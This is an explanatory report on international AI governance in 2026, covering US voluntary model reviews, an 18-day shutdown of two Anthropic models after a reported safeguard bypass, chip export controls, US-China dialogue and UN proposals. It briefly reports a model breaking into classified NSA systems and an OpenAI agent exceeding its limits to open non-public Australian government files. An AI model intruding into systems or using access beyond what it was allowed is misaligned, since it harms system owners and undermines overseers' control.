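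The US government has set up a voluntary process for reviewing AI models before release, under Executive Order 14409. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, notes that companies cite these tests as evidence that they are acting responsibly. The White House accord with AI companies is also voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

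Voluntary reviews can work while companies value the government's approval. They are less reliable when a test would delay an important release or a rival declines to take part. Other countries would also have little reason to accept an American company's voluntary promise as proof that the United States was keeping an agreement.

Even binding state laws depend on federal politics. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal, according to Common Dreams. A later bill would have imposed a temporary ban. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If an international agreement relied on California to supervise American developers, other governments would have to worry that Congress or a federal judge could end that supervision.

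### The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models

The US government can act forcefully without an AI law. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was unusually good at cyberattacks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration responded with the executive order on voluntary reviews, and Anthropic later released a more limited model, Fable 5, to the public.

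In June US officials, concerned about a report that someone had found a way round a model's safeguards, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5. They used export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States.

Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days. About two weeks after the suspension, the Commerce Department allowed roughly 100 American institutions to use Anthropic's most capable model, according to Accascina. European officials complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington.

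The suspension took effect worldwide because Anthropic controlled the computers that ran the models. But the measure was crude because a directive aimed at foreigners also cut off American users.

Other governments had no part in the decision and no established way to examine the evidence. They might have agreed that the models were dangerous, or suspected Washington of giving American institutions an advantage. National officials would still have had to act first, but an international body could have reviewed the evidence within days of the shutdown, much as the OPCW confirmed Britain's findings after the Salisbury poisoning.

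### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

On 23 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government website for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A later government review found that the agent had not accessed any sensitive personal data. The breach involved a foreign product that was still in testing and had not yet reached customers.

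Australia had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws rather than pass a general AI act. Its criminal law bans unauthorised access to restricted data and can apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia. But prosecutors would normally have to prove that a person or company meant to get into the portal and knew it was forbidden, which is difficult if an agent exceeded its limits without anyone at the company telling it to. Privacy law can also apply to foreign companies that do business in Australia, but given the review's finding about personal data, there is little to punish under it.

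The Australian government could stop buying OpenAI's products, or pass a law requiring independent tests before AI is sold in Australia. OpenAI would probably prefer to comply, but Australia has far fewer customers than the EU and would lose more if the company left. The government could also ask the United States to investigate. Washington could treat that request as a favour, because international law usually holds a government responsible for a private company's actions only if the government directed them or failed in a duty to prevent the harm.

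An agreement could turn that favour into an obligation by requiring the developer's home government, which can question the company's staff and search its offices, to investigate and give the victim the results. Australia would not need a global agency with powers to punish OpenAI, though it might want a neutral body to examine the logs if it doubted the American findings.

### Chip export controls

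Export controls are the strongest measure that one state has taken to limit another's AI development. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers.

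In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to develop their own chips, and guessed that the companies were many years behind.

Chinese developers can get around controls on chip shipments by renting computing power in a third country. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict this too, by tightening the rules on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use. Smuggling is another way around the controls. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes scrutiny of alleged smuggling of top-end chips to China just before the two presidents met in November.

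Export controls show that a country can harm a rival without an international vote. But they don't enforce an agreement, because China has not promised to limit its training and cannot regain access to the chips by meeting any condition. Bessent described America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the United States has a reason to keep the controls whatever China does about safety. Miller identified this problem with sanctions that offer no credible relief.

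The controls may also become less effective over time, because each restriction gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. That industry would reduce America's ability to punish violations of a later AI agreement. China can retaliate as well. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need.

### The US–China dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry described the same two measures but called the talks an AI dialogue, although the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear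 which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power station during a test, China might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government currently has a clear way to reassure the other in such a case.

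The channel will work only if both governments find out about incidents quickly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects control of nuclear weapons.

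Triolo's first step is a form of national enforcement. A government can't warn a rival about an incident that one of its own companies has hidden from it. Even a good reporting law would not guarantee a warning if the incident began in a military laboratory. The channel also gives neither country a right to investigate the other's account.

Trump and Xi met again on 18 and 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in every military decision, then that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without a human. Under the last version, officers could order an attack and leave an AI system to choose every target.

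The commitment extends one from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent mentioned safeguards besides human involvement but did not describe any means of verification. Verification would be hard because a satellite can't show whether an officer approved a strike or merely watched a machine order it, and an inspector would need to see command systems that no government wants to reveal.

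The agreement might hold without verification, because neither government wants to lose control of its own forces. That incentive could weaken in a war if waiting for human approval made missile defence too slow. The rules on submarine warfare broke down for a similar reason.

Chris McGuire, a former American national-security official, suggested after September that the two governments might already have gone about as far as their relationship allowed. Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

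### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN can assess AI risks and bring governments together, but it has no AI inspectors. The General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 to review published research each year. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

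The panel can still influence governments. In September it called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. But its job is to assess evidence others have produced. Accascina points out that the UN has no technical staff who can examine a developer's work. He proposes that the UN set up a small testing unit and that companies extend their existing voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes to include it. This would help countries that cannot test frontier models themselves, but companies could withdraw.

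On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Either the United States or China could veto any binding AI rules in the Council.

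The divisions go beyond the two AI powers. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Russia had proposed the text, which opposed a monopoly on AI by a few companies and states and excluded military uses. Russia's deputy UN ambassador accused Western governments of making excuses to delay important decisions. Many governments that want international rules therefore disagree about whose text to support.

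The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, is working on technical standards for AI agents. These could set out how an agent proves its identity and what records it must keep, but governments would still have to make companies follow them.

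In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested the city as its headquarters. China wants it to coordinate rules and give developing countries more access to AI, which appeals to governments that fear depending on American companies. The proposal is mainly about cooperation, and an organisation based on it would be better suited to sharing technology and standards than to investigating China, its host.

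### Calls for an international institution

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders signed it at first, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, and by mid-October more than 30 countries supported it. The United States and China did not sign.

The signatories want mandatory tests before developers deploy a model, independent evaluation and common procedures for reporting incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability. According to A News, Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. The signatories do not propose penalties, so the institution would be closer to an inspection agency than to a supranational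 body.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further five days later and proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. He suggested the ITU as a model for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, since the two jobs need different institutions. He acknowledged that governments do not trust one another, and suggested starting with comparable safety tests and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had supported the idea. They argue that countries without large AI companies still use AI in public services and deserve a say in how developers build it.

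Several technology leaders also favour international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council in September that governments should cooperate on common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to have access similar to that of a company's employees, much as Fudenberg and Koh suggest for exposing a secret race.

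Others have endorsed a stronger institution. Bill Gates suggested in 2023 that governments consider a global AI body similar to the IAEA. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, favoured an international research centre for the most advanced AI, with a separate body to monitor unsafe projects. In July 2026 staff at several leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, according to Fortune (2026). They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand them.

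Company leaders have a commercial reason to want shared rules and verification that their rivals follow them, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers. But a rule that large companies can easily afford might keep out smaller ones, so governments should not let the companies write the standards alone.

### Objections to a central body

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports mandatory testing but thinks governments should build expertise in many countries before creating a central institution. His model is the internet, which separate organisations manage by each doing a narrower job under shared technical standards. After a malicious program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, countries and companies formed many emergency teams, and in 1990 those teams created a forum for exchanging information. He wants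 national AI testing institutes to cooperate similarly, with common methods and an accreditation system to show which institutes can safely handle frontier models.

This network could find problems that one agency would miss. A tester in Nairobi, for example, may notice failures in local languages that Californian engineers would not think to test for. Governments would also depend less on companies for evidence. But Komaitis accepts that AI is much more concentrated than the internet, and his institutes would need access to models that a few companies control. A network without legal powers could compare results from willing developers but could not force a reluctant company or a military laboratory to provide access.

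Nabil also opposes a single agency because AI raises different problems in different fields. An expert on medical software may know little about autonomous weapons. This is a strong reason to divide the work of writing rules, but a weaker objection to a small agency that only inspects the largest training runs.

The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru in October that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be practically impossible, because countries keep advanced work secret and civilian and military users often need the same technology. AI also spreads quickly and becomes part of many other systems. His argument, like similar objections to the nuclear analogy, is stronger against controls on copied models than against a limit on large new training runs.

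The Trump administration objects to global AI governance mainly on political grounds. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Kratsios rejected it because he thought bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI's benefits, as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* adds that the administration fears burdensome rules and growing Chinese influence over international bodies. The administration would prefer other countries to adopt American technology and the standards that come with it.

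Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. In the same debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to this kind of argument by saying that the danger lay in technology without accountability, and he called for independent oversight. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves so that they would not depend on a few companies.

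The US administration shut off two models in June and negotiated an incident channel with China in September, so it accepts some limits on AI. It objects most strongly to letting an international institution decide them. Common rules for testing and incident reporting that each government enforces at home would therefore have a better chance of American support than a global agency, though they would do less to reassure China.

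### A treaty against superintelligence

Some campaigners think testing and gradual cooperation are far from enough to address the danger. In October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to CBS News, they wanted the ban to stay until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and strong public support. Signatories included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump.

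Miotti argues for an international treaty under which each member would stop anyone on its territory from developing superintelligence. Members would monitor other countries through satellites and the narrow chip supply chain, and respond to a violation with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. He thinks governments must act soon, because better software and smaller chips may eventually make a dangerous project too small to find.

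Miotti's plan relies on states to enforce the rules at home and against one another, and doesn't require an agency with the power to punish. He expects it to work because, in his view, no government has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. If governments accepted that, they would be in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to comply as long as it trusted the others to do the same. But a government that expected to control superintelligence would still have a reason to cheat.

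Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to act without waiting for a treaty. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to require licences to build or release AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety standards. He also wants a halt to AI that repeatedly improves itself. Australia, for example, could adopt the market ban immediately, but it could not stop a Californian company from training a model for its own use.

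A treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it. A limit on computing, as in the MIRI draft, would give inspectors something they could measure. Members would also have to decide who judges whether scientists agree strongly enough to lift the ban.
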